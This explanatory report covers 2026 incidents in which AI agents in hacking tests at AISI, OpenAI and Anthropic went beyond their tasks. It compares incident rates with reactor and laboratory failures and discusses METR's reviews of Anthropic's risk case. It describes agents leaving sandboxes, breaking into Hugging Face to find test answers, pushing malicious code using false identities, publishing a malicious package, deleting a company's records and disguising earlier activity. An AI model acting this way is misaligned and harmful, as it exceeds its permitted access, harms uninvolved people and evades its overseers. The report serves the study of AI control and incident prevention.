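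The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July with seven models. It deliberately left internet access on and the developers' hacking safeguards off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten runs went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code. The most serious attempts all failed, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

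AISI discovered the behaviour on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and the exercise had no live monitoring. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for older cases.

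The rate varied greatly between models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine runs out of 43 (21%) for Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did it in one run out of 35. The other five models never did it in 44 combined runs, though by the rule of three their joint rate could still be as high as 7%. The ten runs in which it happened were not independent, since some agents found and used what an earlier one had left online.

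OpenAI's incident was larger and lasted longer. During training in late May, agents that should have had no internet access found ways to get online and to communicate with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal team saw some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know its significance. They closed the weaknesses they had found and resumed hacking tests. By 8 July, the day the repaired service came back, agents had found another way out. Over the following days they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test.

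An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity on its side, and says the models also used four accounts on other services. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and began building stricter sandboxes.

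In a separate case, a long-running internal OpenAI model left a sandbox and posted on the software-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI paused the model and later restored it.

These events prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have had internet access. On 30 July it reported three incidents involving six runs. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

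In August, while preparing files for outside investigators, Anthropic found a batch of transcripts it had missed. They contained a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

A set-up mistake caused all four incidents. It left the internet open in tests built by the same outside partner, although the models had been told in their instructions that it was closed. Anthropic believes that isolating the tests properly would have prevented all four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts this accidental access with the access AISI had allowed on purpose.

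Anthropic has since added monitors that can block an action before it takes effect, set requirements for its partners and added similar situations to its pre-release tests. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is progress, but the newer models took such actions only after writing that the situation was simulated, so their behaviour on a real network could be better or worse.

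### What counts as an attempt

The table sets the three records side by side.

| Record | Failures | Exposure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactors, to March 2011 | 5 core melts in 3 accidents | 14,500 reactor-years | 1 melt in 2,900, or 1 accident in 4,800 |
| US high-containment laboratories, 2004–2010 | 4 infections | 2,044 laboratory-years | 1 in 511 |
| AISI's July exercise | 10 runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
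| Anthropic's first search | 6 runs that entered outside systems | 141,000 transcripts | 1 in 23,500 |

The AI rates depend heavily on the choice of denominator. Dividing all seven of Anthropic's runs by the 481 million transcripts of the wider search gives one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the figure in the table. Neither rate measures the hazard of a control protocol, because most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to do harm, and nobody has counted the transcripts that gave it one. Runs are also a less uniform unit than reactor-years, since a run can last a few minutes or more than a day.

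The danger was also concentrated in tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved. These made up 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the break-in, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up in those discussions. A developer would have measured a much lower rate of trouble using only solvable tasks, and a much higher rate using only impossible ones.

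To measure what the models could do, all three organisations had also switched off safeguards that the customer versions have. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public model Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The high rates in these tests therefore should not be applied to ordinary use. They are better evidence of what happens when one layer of protection is missing and everyone assumes the others will hold.

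Reactors and pathogens also differ from AI agents in a more basic way, because they don't plan. A better sea wall at TEPCO's plant would not have made the tsunami higher. AISI's worst case was different because the agent tried to make its earlier activity look harmless after someone challenged it. But these models were still trying to finish their assigned tasks, and Anthropic found no sign in its own four incidents of a goal beyond the task or an attempt to hide evidence. The record therefore contains no known example of a patient adversary, though it would probably look the same if one existed and had not yet acted.

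Most of the recorded failures were also recoverable. Three Mile Island released little radiation, most laboratory infections spread no further, and the companies that the AI agents broke into could replace their passwords, although they could not take back copied data. None of the 17 runs that AISI and Anthropic reported caused a catastrophe. Even if those runs had been independent, up to about one in six such failures could still be catastrophic, and the evidence is weaker than that because they were not independent.

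### Safety that rests on weakness

A low rate of serious harm may mean that safeguards are strong or that AI systems are not yet capable enough to get past them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covered models up to 15 July and rated the risk of misaligned models causing a catastrophe as low. One step in its argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm unnoticed.

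METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring also looked weaker to them after they saw examples that the company had withheld from the public version.

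The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues ran no new tests and based their conclusion only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

If they are right, the present low risk is weak evidence about future risk. Suppose an attempt causes a breach only if the model is capable enough to carry it out and the safeguards fail to stop it. In one case, the model is capable enough one time in 100,000 and the safeguards stop half of those attempts. In another, it is capable enough one time in 200 and the safeguards stop 999 in 1,000. The hazard is one in 200,000 in both cases, so a clean record would not show which one applies. But if a later model is always capable enough, the hazard with the same safeguards rises to 50% in the first case and only 0.1% in the second.

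The risk could rise quickly. Suppose the first case is true, each model makes 10,000 attempts, and each new model is capable enough to succeed ten times as often as the last. The chance of at least one breach is then 5% for the present model, 39% for the next and 99% for the one after that. To keep the risk constant, the developer would have to make the safeguards ten times better with every model. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, in which case the developer might not have time to improve the safeguards.

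METR had much more access for a separate review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the risk from AI systems that automate AI research. METR again found the catastrophic risk from the July models low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A model that is good at research may not be good at covert harm, but if it speeds up AI research, it would also shorten the time before its more capable successors arrive.

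AISI's exercise shows how safety that depends on the limits of a model's abilities can fail. AISI had also given earlier models open internet access, judging the risk acceptable given what those models could do. By its own account, it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable.
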